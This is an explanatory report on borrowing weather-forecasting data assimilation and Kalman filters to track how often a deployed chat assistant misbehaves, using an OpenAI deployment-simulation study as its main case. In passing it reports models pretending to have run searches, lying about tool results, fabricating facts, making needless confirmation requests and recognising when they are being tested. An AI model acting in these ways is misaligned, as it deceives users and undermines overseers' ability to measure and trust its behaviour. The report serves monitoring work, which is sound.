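# Using data assimilation and ensemble methods to predict how deployed AI systems behave over time

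## What data assimilation is and what it would need from a deployed AI system

Data assimilation is a family of methods for updating a computer model's estimate of a system as new observations arrive. The model produces a forecast, and the forecaster corrects it with the observations, giving less weight to whichever is more uncertain. The next forecast starts from the corrected estimate. The methods come from weather prediction and have spread to ocean and climate science. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2017) describes their common aim as estimating the state of a large dynamical system (one that changes over time) from limited information.

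Forecasters usually combine data assimilation with ensemble methods. They run many forecasts, each with a slightly different starting point, model or random noise, and judge the uncertainty from how much the results differ.

Like the atmosphere, a chat assistant with millions of users changes over time, and its operator sees only part of what it does. The operator wants to predict how often the assistant will misbehave next week and to know how much to trust that prediction. Weather forecasters' methods may help, but they rely on conditions that the atmosphere meets and an AI system may not.

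### How a weather service runs the cycle

The Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Observations are the basis of it all* gives an example. At 06 UTC (universal time), the service computes a forecast that reaches past noon. At noon, it takes the forecast for that time as a first guess, corrects it with new observations, and starts the next forecast from the result rather than from the observations alone. The Met Office, the British weather service, does this every six hours for its global model and every hour for its detailed UK model.

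Weather services keep the old short-range forecast because it fills gaps in the new observations by carrying forward what earlier observations showed. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control, according to ECMWF's *From space to forecast*. Most come from satellites. Even so, observations cover the globe unevenly and contain errors, so they never give a complete picture, according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on the subject.

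The forecast also needs the observations. According to the Met Office, errors arise because the model represents physical processes imperfectly and because it starts from conditions that nobody knows exactly. Without observations to correct it, the model drifts away from the real atmosphere.

In data assimilation, the *state* is the set of quantities the forecaster tracks, such as temperature, pressure and wind at many points. The *forecast model* predicts the next state from the present one. The *observation operator* converts a state into the readings the instruments should give, so that forecasts and measurements can be compared in the same terms. For example, a weather station records wind speed and direction, while the Met Office's model holds separate eastward and northward components. The *innovation* is the difference between the actual readings and the expected ones. The *gain* is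 the share of the innovation that the forecaster adds to the forecast. It is close to 1 when the instruments are much more reliable than the forecast, and close to 0 when they are much less reliable. The corrected state is the *analysis*.

Data assimilation can also correct quantities that nobody measured. If a station reports a fall in pressure, the Met Office's system also adjusts the nearby wind in its model, because it has estimates of how errors in pressure and wind are correlated.

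A few more terms are used to evaluate forecasts. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the ensemble members around their mean. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, events given a 70 percent chance should happen about 70 percent of the time. *Skill* is how much a forecast reduces error compared with a simple reference forecast. For AI systems, the most important reference is *persistence*, the forecast that the next value will equal the last one measured.

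### The same cycle for a chat assistant

In 2025, a new misbehaviour appeared in ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI. They report that their *graders* (models or people that label whether an output shows a given behaviour) flagged it in about 35 of every 100,000 replies from a later model, GPT-5.4.

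Suppose the operator of a chat assistant wants to track this one behaviour week by week. The state is then a single number, the *misbehaviour rate*, which is the share of conversations in which the behaviour occurs. The observing network is a weekly sample of 100,000 conversations and a grader. In an invented example, the forecast for the week is 32 per 100,000 and the grader flags 40, so the innovation is 8. If the operator trusts the forecast and the measurement equally, the gain is one half and the analysis is 36, which becomes the starting point for next week's forecast. It would be a mistake to simply adopt the 40, because chance alone moves a count of that size by about six in either direction. If the grader is known to miss, for example, one case in five, the observation operator accounts for those misses, so that a true rate of 50 should produce about 40 flags.

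The rate measured before release probably won't stay accurate, so an operator can't rely on it alone. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), Chan pointed out that users put a model into far more situations than its testers did, find prompts nobody tried, and connect it to new tools. Williams and colleagues add world events, seasonal patterns of use and changes in privacy settings. Operators also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. An assistant with a memory answers the same question differently after a month of notes about its user. Users learn too, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) argues that once people adapt to a deployed model, the model becomes part of the process that generates the data, and that a benchmark score does not estimate anything about that process.

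Operators also replace the model itself. In the OpenAI data, the measured rate of hateful content per 100,000 replies went from 11 with GPT-5 to 38 with GPT-5.1, down to 18 with GPT-5.2 and back up to 39 with GPT-5.4. The rate for a typical category of misbehaviour changed more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues warn that system-prompt updates and other adjustments during deployment complicate this comparison, and some of the movement may be counting noise. That makes it hard to isolate the effect of a new model, but the cause matters little for predicting next week's rate. A measurement from before release would have missed the change either way.

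Interest in predicting AI behaviour predates all of these figures. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposed it as a separate research field, and Chan suggested scoring developers on how well they predict unseen test results. Data assimilation would add repeated correction of the predictions as new observations arrive.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no clear published case of the whole cycle running on the behaviour rates of a deployed language model, though pieces of it exist. *CENTRY* (2026) specifies a complete loop as an algorithm, in which a model predicts a system's next behaviour, compares the prediction with the outcome, and updates itself. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) recommends using production logs to revise estimates made before release. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026)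 gives rules for when to re-estimate answer quality from new traffic, but it tested only the static estimator and left the rules for later work.

The company paper *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to a weather service's routine. Liu ran eight-hour forecasts on six production profiles of language-model agents for 15 days, using several methods, including a Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for merging a forecast with a measurement. The forecasts predicted a health score from 0 to 100, built from 20 runtime signals such as response delays, database condition and repeated tool calls. By design, the system reads no dialogue text, so it could not tell an honest answer from a deceptive one. Plain exponential smoothing, a running average that favours recent values, beat the Kalman filter, with an average error of about 1.2 points. But the score's standard deviation was only 2.9, so guessing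 the long-run average every time would have come within two or three points. The paper's counts and error figures also differ from passage to passage. The paper is evidence that someone can keep such a loop running in production, but it offers little evidence about misbehaviour.

### Work that sounds similar

A search for "Kalman filter" or "data assimilation" together with "AI" brings up a good deal of research on other subjects.

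Much of the work combining data assimilation with AI uses AI to forecast physical systems, such as the weather. *A Score Filter Enhanced Data Assimilation Framework for Data-Driven Dynamical Systems* (2026), for instance, trains neural networks to predict how a system evolves. In long runs, the networks take their own earlier predictions as input, so errors accumulate, and data assimilation corrects the forecast. This report is instead about forecasting the behavior of the AI system itself.

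Two other papers build filters into a language model or its training, but neither tracks the behaviour of a released system. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) puts a filter inside the network, where it treats the features of each token (a word or piece of a word) as a noisy observation of a hidden state. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) uses a filter during fine-tuning to track how hard each training prompt currently is for the model and choose the next batch.

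Some theoretical work also describes language models as if they were filters. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, showed small open models 100 rolls of a loaded die whose favoured face changed halfway through. The models' predictions resembled those of a filter that gradually forgets old evidence. Kiruluta (2026), in *Filtering Beats Fine-Tuning*, derives equations of the same family for how a model adapts to its prompt. In this work the language model estimates a die or a task, whereas an operator tracking a misbehaviour rate estimates the model itself from the outside.

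### Six conditions for borrowing the method

Data assimilation works for weather because the atmosphere and its observing network meet certain conditions. The case for using it on a deployed AI system depends on how strong the evidence is that the system meets them too.

1. Some model forecasts the state better than persistence. Meteorologists have equations for how air moves. Nobody has equations for what an assistant's users will do next week, and the recent past is hard to beat. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) froze predictions of which brands language models would name and checked them for up to seven weeks; what a model had answered to the same question before was a strong predictor throughout. Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4, which they made by replaying older conversations through the new model, beat the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories,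 but not on the average score. If nothing better than "no change" turns up, the cycle still runs, with "no change" as its forecast. What comes out is a running average of the measurements. That is a useful thing to have, since it damps the counting noise, but it takes very little from meteorology.

2. Measurement errors are known and not systematically biased. Random errors cancel out over many observations. A shared bias does not, and a cycle that takes in biased measurements will settle on a wrong value with ever narrower error ranges around it. ECMWF uses weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft to catch biases in its satellite data. The operator's instrument is typically a grader that is itself a language model, and *Who Drifted* (2026) describes the awkward result: a provider can update the grader without notice, and an alarm then leaves open whether the assistant got worse or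 the grader changed. Its remedy is to keep re-grading a fixed set of items with human labels. If the scores on those move, the grader has moved. The fixed items do the job of the weather balloons.

3. Information outlives the delay between observations. By the time ECMWF has finished an analysis, the newest observations in it are about two hours old. That costs little, because the state of the atmosphere now says a lot about the state tomorrow. An operator has to sample conversations, remove personal details, grade them and check the grades. Williams and colleagues scored their GPT-5.4 forecasts on traffic from the 7th to the 21st day after release. If the operator of an assistant rewrites the system prompt on day 22, an analysis of those two weeks describes an assistant that no longer exists.

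4. Ensemble spread reflects real error. The Met Office uses an ensemble to help judge how uncertain its first guess is, and that judgement helps set the weights. When the members agree too closely, the forecaster trusts the forecast too much and brushes off observations that contradict it. Agreement is cheap if all members share a flaw. For calculator hacking, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and then measured 35.2. They put most of their largest errors down to differences between the replay environment and the real one. A hundred forecasts from that same environment would probably have agreed with each other nicely, at around the wrong number.

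5. Changes are gradual, or someone notices the jumps. The laws of physics are the same on Tuesday as they were on Monday. An assistant can get a new underlying model overnight, and the history of the old one is then a poorer guide: in the brand study, one model's past answers predicted another's less well than its own. A cycle tuned to slow *drift* (gradual change in the system, its users or its inputs) reads the first surprising week as noise and corrects only part of the way, so it can lag for many cycles. An operator who knows the release date can widen the uncertainty by hand on that day. An outside auditor, or a firm that rents the model from someone else, may have only the measurements to go by.

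6. The system does not react to being measured or forecast in ways the model leaves out. A thundercloud behaves no differently when someone points a radar at it. Language models can often recognise a test: when Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from traditional evaluations as evaluations, against 5.4 percent of those from real traffic. That shows an ability to tell the two apart, which is not yet a change in behaviour, and grading ordinary conversations after the fact avoids most of the difficulty. The operator's own reaction is harder to avoid. If a forecast of rising misbehaviour leads to a fix, the rise never comes and the forecast scores badly for having been useful. A forecast model can allow for this if it takes the planned response as one of its inputs, as *CENTRY* does by making each prediction conditional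 on the regulatory action chosen.

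## How a forecast and an observation are merged

In the calculator-hacking example the gain was one half, because the operator trusted the forecast and the measurement equally. The Kalman filter replaces that judgement with a calculation. For a single quantity it needs two numbers: P, the variance of the forecast's error, and R, the variance of the observation's error. (Variance is the standard deviation squared.) One cycle then takes four lines:

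```
gain                     K = P / (P + R)
analysis                 forecast + K × (observation − forecast)
analysis variance        (1 − K) × P
next forecast variance   analysis variance + Q
```

The third line always lowers the variance, since even a poor observation adds some information. The fourth line raises it again by adding Q, the variance of whatever happens between cycles that the forecast model doesn't predict. As written, the fourth line is for a forecast of "no change". In the atmosphere, small errors also grow on their own, and if they double in each cycle, the analysis variance quadruples before Q is added.

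### A worked update

In this example with invented numbers, an operator forecasts that a misbehaviour will occur in 40 of every 100,000 conversations this week, and estimates the uncertainty as a factor of 2. The grader then flags 70 conversations in a sample of 100,000.

Rates like this are easier to handle as logarithms, because a rate can't fall below zero and its errors tend to be proportional to its size. "Uncertain by a factor of 2" then means that one standard deviation either way runs from 20 to 80. On the log scale that standard deviation is ln 2, or 0.69, so the variance P is 0.48.

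The observation has two sources of error. Chance in a count of 70 contributes a variance of 1/70, or 0.014. The operator also thinks the grader's rate could be off by a factor of 1.3, which contributes (ln 1.3)², or 0.069. Together they make R about 0.083. Most of that comes from the grader, so sampling more conversations would hardly help. (The calculation treats the grader's error as fresh noise each week, not as a lasting bias.)

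The gain is the forecast variance divided by the sum of the forecast and observation variances, which is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.083), or about 0.85. The innovation is the difference between the observation of 70 and the forecast of 40 on a log scale, which is ln(70/40), or about 0.56. Adding 85 percent of the innovation to the log of the forecast raises the estimate from 40 to about 64.

| Step | Rate per 100,000 | Uncertain by a factor of about | Variance on the log scale |
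| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | 40 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Observation | 70 | 1.3 | 0.083 |
| Analysis | 64 | 1.3 | 0.071 |
| Forecast for next week | 64 | 1.4 | 0.121 |

The last row assumes that the true rate typically drifts by a factor of 1.25 in a week, which makes Q about 0.05.

Next week's gain will be lower, about 0.59, because the forecast has become more reliable and the grader hasn't. If nothing else changes, the gain settles near 0.53. The filter is then equivalent to exponential smoothing, with each week counting for a bit less than half as much as the week after it. Liu found that exponential smoothing beat a Kalman filter. But a Kalman filter with a no-change forecast and the right variances should match the best exponential smoother, so Liu's filter probably lost more because of its variances or forecast model than because of the merging.

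The log scale cannot represent a week with no flags, because zero has no logarithm, and such weeks are common for rare behaviours. An operator tracking rare behaviours would have to apply Bayes' rule to the counts themselves, which uses the same idea but takes more computing.

### Why these weights

The error of the analysis is (1 − K) times the forecast's error plus K times the observation's error. If the two errors are independent, its variance is (1 − K)²P + K²R. This variance is smallest when K equals P / (P + R), where it equals (1 − K)P. As long as both errors average zero and the operator knows P and R, no other weighted average has a smaller expected squared error, whether or not the errors follow a bell curve.

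If the errors are also Gaussian, and both the forecast model and the observation operator are linear, the Kalman filter is the exact solution, as Carrassi and colleagues explain. Multiplying two bell curves gives another bell curve, and a linear model can shift or stretch a bell curve but the result is still a bell curve. A mean and a variance therefore hold everything that the past observations imply about the present state, and no other estimator can do better. Whoever runs the filter can then discard the old data.

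The weak point is the values assumed for P and R. *A Review of Innovation-Based Methods to Jointly Estimate Model and Observation Error* (Tandeo, Ailliot and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a slowly changing simulated quantity observed with noise. The paper reconstructs the quantity with a Kalman smoother, a version of the filter that also uses later observations to improve earlier estimates. With the right variances, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value 95 percent of the time. When the assumed model and observation variances were both made too small in the same proportion, the estimates were as accurate as before, because the gain depends only on the ratio of the two, but the intervals contained the true value only 36 percent of the time. An operator who made the same error would publish sensible rates with error ranges that were far too narrow, and could not detect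 the problem from the rates alone.

### Several behaviours at once

For an operator who tracks 20 behaviours, the state is a list of 20 rates and P becomes a table called the covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each forecast. The other entries record how the forecast errors vary together, such as whether an operator who underestimates one behaviour usually underestimates another. The gain has the same form as before, K = PHᵀ(HPHᵀ + R)⁻¹, where H is the observation operator written as a matrix.

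The off-diagonal entries let a measurement of one behaviour correct the forecast of another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the operator also forecasts how often the assistant says it has read a document it never opened. The forecast is 20 per 100,000, uncertain by a factor of 2, and its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with those of the first behaviour. Nobody graded for this second behaviour this week. Its gain is the covariance divided by the variance of the innovation, 0.29 / 0.56, or about 0.51. The innovation of 0.56 in the first behaviour therefore raises the estimate of the second from 20 to about 27, and the uncertainty of that estimate shrinks from a factor of 2 to about 1.8.

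A filter can use the correlation between two estimates to correct the second from an observation of the first. The Met Office corrects winds from a pressure reading in this way, and the same method could greatly reduce the grading an operator has to do. But if the real correlation is zero, the filter moves the second estimate for no reason and also narrows its error range.

### The ensemble Kalman filter

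A weather model's state has about a billion variables, by Carrassi and colleagues' estimate, so its covariance matrix would have about 10¹⁸ entries. Nobody can store that, let alone update it every six hours. The ensemble Kalman filter, which Geir Evensen introduced in 1994, estimates the covariances from a modest number of parallel forecasts instead. It works like this:

1. Draw a set of starting states, say 50, whose mean and spread match the latest analysis.
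2. Run the forecast model from each one, adding a different random disturbance of variance Q to each result.
3. Compute the variances and covariances of the 50 results around their mean. These stand in for P.
4. Compute the gain from them with the usual formula.
5. Give each member its own copy of the observation, with a random error of variance R added, and correct each member towards its own copy.
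6. Start the next forecasts from the 50 corrected members.

Step 5 adds noise to data that already contain some because the members would bunch together too tightly if they all moved towards the same number. Without the added noise, the uncertainty after the update in the worked example would be a factor of 1.1 instead of 1.3. Another family of methods, the square-root filters, computes the correct spread directly and needs no added noise.

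Twenty behaviours need only 210 distinct variances and covariances, so an operator wouldn't need an ensemble to save storage. An ensemble would be useful if the forecast comes from a simulation, such as replaying old conversations through a new model, because there is no formula for how an error at the start affects the result. Running the simulation many times shows that effect. The forecast model needn't be a set of physical equations. Ozan, Nóvoa and colleagues (2025), in *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning*, ran an ensemble Kalman filter on a simulated chaotic system with few and noisy sensors, once with simplified equations as the forecast model and once with a small neural network. The filter's estimates were good enough for a controller to suppress the chaos.

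### Small ensembles, inflation and localization

The error from using a finite ensemble shrinks only with the square root of the ensemble's size. An ensemble of 20 will typically show a correlation of about 0.23, positive or negative, between two unrelated quantities, and an ensemble of 100 will show about 0.10. Twenty behaviours form 190 pairs, so some of the false correlations will be much larger than these typical values.

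Each false correlation wrongly shifts the estimate of an unrelated quantity and reduces its variance. The shifts tend to cancel because their directions are random, but the variance reductions accumulate because they occur whether the correlation is positive or negative. Each reduction is roughly 4 percent for a correlation of typical size in an ensemble of 20 and a gain of 0.85. Over many observations and cycles, the ensemble's spread becomes far too small to reflect the real uncertainty. According to Carrassi and colleagues, an ensemble filter on a large geophysical system almost always fails without countermeasures.

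Localization reduces the effect of false correlations. Real correlations in the atmosphere fade with distance, so forecasters multiply each covariance by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as the two places get further apart, or they update each place using only nearby observations. Both methods lose some real long-distance connections and can disturb the physical balance between, for example, pressure and wind.

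An operator can't borrow the usual distance rule for a chat assistant's behaviours, because there is no defined distance between, for example, fabricated citations and hateful content. A study that tracked carbon dioxide along with the weather is a better precedent. The researchers set carbon dioxide's correlations to zero for every weather variable except wind, which carries the gas. An operator could likewise allow correlations only between behaviours that share a plausible cause, such as the same tool. Someone has to judge which behaviours qualify before seeing which correlations are convenient.

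Inflation counteracts the loss of spread. The simplest kind multiplies every member's distance from the mean by a number slightly above 1. Other kinds add random noise or restore part of the spread that the ensemble had before the update. Inflation compensates for sampling error and for flaws in the forecast model that Q leaves out. Tandeo and colleagues point out that multiplying makes the spread grow too much where observations are sparse, because there are too few of them to reduce it. For an operator, this would happen with behaviours that are graded once a quarter.

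Someone has to choose these settings, usually by running the filter repeatedly. *Auto-differentiable data assimilation* (Adrian, Sanz-Alonso and Willett, 2026) automates the search. Its method runs the filter over a stretch of past observations, scores the result, adjusts the inflation factor and the forecast model together, and repeats until they settle. It doesn't need the true states, which an operator never has. But weekly grading yields only 52 observations a year, which is little data for learning a forecast model and a filter at the same time.

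### Cycling a learned model

The classic results come from forecast models built on physics. Any forecast model for an assistant's behaviour will have to be learned from data or assumed, so it matters whether the assimilation cycle still works with a learned model. Weather researchers have tested this, and they can compare the results with a good record of what the atmosphere did.

In *Ensemble data assimilation to diagnose AI-based weather prediction models*, Kotsuki, Shiraishi and Okazaki (2025) used ClimaX, a Microsoft neural network that learns to predict weather from past records. They trained it on ten years of data at six-hour intervals, then ran a 20-member ensemble Kalman filter with it every six hours through 2017. The synthetic observations were values from the historical record at a fixed set of stations, plus random noise of a known size.

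When ClimaX ran only on its own forecasts, it eventually produced absurd weather, with extreme cold over the Pacific. With regular observations, it remained stable and close to the real atmosphere for the whole year at localization scales of 500, 600 and 700 km. At 400 km it was stable but less accurate, and at 800 km the filter failed after September. The filter also improved estimates of quantities that no station had reported, such as the height of pressure surfaces, so at least some of the learned covariances were real. Winds showed no clear improvement.

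The ClimaX filter needed inflation factors above 5, compared with about 2 at most for a comparable system with a physics-based model. Small differences between the ClimaX members grew too slowly, so the members stayed too similar. Because Kotsuki and colleagues had added the observation errors themselves, they also knew the exact size of those errors, which an operator would not.

Tests with real observations have given mixed results. Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues (2024), in *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, ran a deliberately hard test in which the filter received only surface pressure and had to infer everything else. Four of the five learned or partly learned models broke down within four weeks. The fifth, which has randomness built into its forecasts, kept working, but its errors were 20 to 40 percent larger than those of a physics-based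 model. One of the models that failed, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, ran stably once they smoothed out its growing noise. It then matched the pressure readings about as well as the physics-based model, but its errors higher up in the atmosphere were nearly three times as large.

Later systems did better. Takeshima, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation*, fed ClimaX real readings from weather balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites and kept it stable for two years. They tried two inflation methods, and the one that usually suits physics-based models failed while the other worked. Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, used GraphCast only for the differences between ensemble members and a physics-based model for the central forecast. Over a month of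 real observations, that combination needed no more inflation than a fully physics-based system and was at least as accurate, except near the top of the model.

So a learned model can run in the assimilation cycle, and its performance depends on the observations, the tuning and the task. Its typical weakness is in the covariances, which ordinary tests of forecast accuracy don't examine. These models were also trained on a lot of data. Ten years at six-hour intervals gives more than 14,000 states of the atmosphere, far more than weekly measurements of any deployed assistant could have provided so far.

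### Checking the filter against its own misses

An operator never sees the true rate, so they cannot check the analysis directly. But they do see the innovations every week, and if the filter is set up correctly, the innovations have three properties.

They average zero. If the grader keeps finding more than the forecast implied, something is biased, though the average alone can't say whether it is the forecast or the grader. (A constant grader bias can even pass this test, because the estimate settles at the biased level and the innovations go back to averaging zero.)

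The innovations have variance P + R. In the worked example that is 0.56, so a typical innovation is a factor of about 2.1, and the actual one, a factor of 1.75, was unremarkable. Once the gain has settled, P + R is about 0.18, and the observation should fall within a factor of 1.5 of the forecast in roughly two weeks out of three. If the innovations are regularly larger than this, P or R is too small.

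When the gain is right, the innovations are also uncorrelated from one week to the next. For a no-change forecast, the covariance between successive innovations is P − K(P + R), which is zero exactly when K is P / (P + R). If the gain is too low, each correction is too small and the next innovation tends to have the same sign, whereas if it is too high, the filter overcorrects by following noise and the signs tend to alternate. Tandeo and colleagues explain what this check adds to the previous one. The variance of the innovations gives only the sum of the forecast and observation error variances, so separating them takes a second equation.

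These checks are slow, because even after a year of weekly cycles, chance alone moves the measured variance by about 20 percent either way and the week-to-week correlation by about 0.14. An operator would catch a gross mistake within months but might never catch a small one. The checks also cover only measured quantities. The smoothed GraphCast run matched its pressure readings well but got the upper atmosphere wrong, and a filter that infers eighteen behaviours from measurements of two others could fail in the same way.

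### Filter divergence

The most important failure for these checks to catch is *filter divergence*, which starts when P is too small. The gain is then also too small, so the analysis stays close to the forecast and its calculated variance is too small. The next forecast starts from that variance, and the filter gives less weight to new data with every cycle. In an ensemble, the members end up close together but far from the truth.

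Setting Q to zero, which assumes that the true rate never changes, can make the filter in the worked example diverge. After 26 weekly updates, the filter's calculated uncertainty is a factor of 1.06 and its gain is just under 4 percent. If the true rate then doubles, the first week's correction raises the estimate by less than 3 percent, and the filter takes about another 26 weeks to cover half the distance to the new rate on the log scale. With Q at its original value, it would cover more than three quarters of the full distance in two weeks.

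Throughout this period, the innovations are more than twice their expected size every week and always have the same sign. An operator who looks at them would notice within a month, but one who looks only at the analysis would see a smooth line with a narrow error band, which is what a well-behaved filter produces when nothing is changing.

Quality control can make an overconfident forecast harder to correct. Weather centres discard readings that lie implausibly far from the forecast, because many of them come from instrument faults. Takeshima and colleagues rejected any observation that differed from the forecast by more than ten times its expected error. With a stricter limit and an overconfident forecast, the same rule would discard the weeks of data that could have corrected it.

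The usual fix is to estimate the inflation factor from the innovations. For a single quantity, the factor that multiplies P is (squared innovation − R) / P. An estimate from one week is much too noisy. In the worked example it is 0.48, which would cut the forecast variance by about half because of a single count. Averaging over many cycles makes the estimate usable, and unlike a fixed factor, it rises when the innovations become larger than the stated uncertainty implies. *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation* (2015) warns that filters with constant inflation remain vulnerable to "catastrophic filter divergence", in which the estimates grow without limit even though the real system stays within bounds. It proposes adding extra inflation only when the filter is malfunctioning, and increasing it as the malfunction gets worse.

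## What could serve as the forecast model

Weather models rest on physical laws, and nobody knows a comparable law for how often an assistant misbehaves. The nearest thing is a piece of bookkeeping:

```
misbehaviour rate = sum over all situations of
    (share of conversations in the situation)
    × (chance that the model misbehaves in it)
```

The formula is true by definition, so it predicts nothing on its own, but it shows what each substitute for a law must assume. Persistence assumes that both factors stay the same, or that their changes cancel. A fitted trend assumes that the total keeps changing as it has so far. Simulation measures the new model's chance of misbehaving before release, and assumes only that the mix of situations stays the same.

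### Persistence and fitted trends

When an operator replaces one model with another, the persistence forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. This forecast takes no effort to make, but it can never predict a change.

Extrapolating a trend requires past measurements, and few are public. Williams and colleagues give production rates for four successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, so each category has three changes. Across nine categories of disallowed content, one change follows another 18 times, and in 11 of those cases the second change reversed the first. An operator who extended the latest change would usually have predicted the wrong direction. Weekly measurements would give a longer series, but operators adjust system prompts and filters over time, so the older points may describe a different system.

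A forecast model can also be fitted to test scores. OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents that accompany its releases, include results on "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For each category of misbehavior, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line on a log scale relating three earlier models' failure rates on these prompts to their rates in production, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's production rate. Three points are very few for a line with two free parameters, and the predictions could be far off. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 11.4.

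### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues' own method replays real conversations through the new model:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a user's message. The part that remains is the *prefix*.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
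4. Have a grader label every reply for each tracked behaviour. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The method simulates one reply per conversation. A real user's reaction to that reply might change the rest of the conversation, but simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the three earlier models. They come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, temporary chats, API use and conversations with file attachments, so the rates may not hold for those uses.

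The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The team scored the April forecasts in its main analysis, but an operator deciding in early March whether to release the model would not have had them.

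The blinding also didn't cover two corrections the team made to its comparison forecasts after seeing the results. One fixed an error that had weakened the Challenging Prompts fit. The other fixed a transcription error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the persistence forecast look too inaccurate. Both corrections reduced the advantage of the team's own method, which is some reason to trust them. But only OpenAI holds the data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison.

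### Direction and level

Simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. When the production rate of a disallowed-content category changed at least 1.5-fold, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent), compared with 7 of 13 (54 percent) for Challenging Prompts. Three of the six Challenging Prompts misses were ties on extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test could not predict a direction. Across all 20 tracked categories, simulation was right for 84 percent of changes that large.

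These directional forecasts compare a simulation of the old model with a simulation of the new one, so a flaw that affects both equally cancels out. The same flaw would still distort a forecast of the rate itself.

The predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on the log scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. A high correlation is easy to reach here, because some behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this rough order right will have one. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for persistence.

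The size of the errors is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and that the largest errors were roughly ten times larger. On the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, persistence was also off by a median factor of about 1.5.

### Simulation against persistence

Simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score, so the data did not support the team's registered hypothesis that simulation would beat persistence.

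The score measures how surprising the observed number of cases would be if the forecast rate were the true one. Common behaviours dominate it because a large relative error on a common behaviour means many unexpected cases. Simulation's advantage over persistence on one common behaviour, lying about tools (misstating or inventing what a tool returned), nearly offset its disadvantage on another, fabricated facts. For lying about tools, simulation predicted 198 cases per 100,000 and the measured rate was 207, while persistence would have predicted 65. For fabricated facts, simulation predicted 127 and the measured rate was 322, while persistence would have predicted 268. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

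To test the average, the team calculated how often simulation would do at least this well if each category's result were equally likely to have gone the other way. It would do so 66 percent of the time (p = 0.66), which is no evidence that simulation is better. With 20 categories, it isn't evidence that persistence is better either. The result also changed with the analysis. Williams and colleagues report that the blind April forecasts won 12 of 20 categories and led on the average score (p = 0.20) until the team corrected the rate of fabricated facts.

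Simulation did better where rates changed more, winning 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, compared with 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Persistence is bound to do well when little changes, and simulation has a fixed bias that can look like a change where there is none.

An operator can't choose a forecast by this rule, because nobody knows before release which rates will change. The operator can only see where the two forecasts disagree. For GPT-5.4, they differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. Simulation was closer to the actual rate in four of these (violent wrongdoing, lying about tools, needless requests for confirmation and stated awareness of being tested), and persistence was closer in the other four (harassment, fabricated facts, calculator hacking and claims of real-world experience). A large disagreement was therefore about as likely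 to come from an error in the simulation as from a real change in behaviour.

The published rates also allow a comparison across releases that Williams and colleagues did not report. The table gives the typical error of each method as a factor, for eight categories of disallowed content. (The typical error is the root-mean-square error on the log scale, converted back to a factor. The trend is a straight line through the logs of all earlier models' rates.)

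| New model | Persistence | Trend | Simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1 | no history | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Each method performs best on one release. The trend's success is the least convincing, because it comes from a line through three zigzagging points, and the same method produced the worst result in the table one release earlier. The table omits extremism because its rates are based on very few cases. Including it changes the figures but not which method performs best on each release. Three releases from one company aren't enough to rank the methods, but they show that a ranking based on any single release would be misleading.

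### The 21-fold miss

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in calculator hacking, where the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2. A persistence forecast would have been 11.0, which is too low by a factor of three instead of 21.

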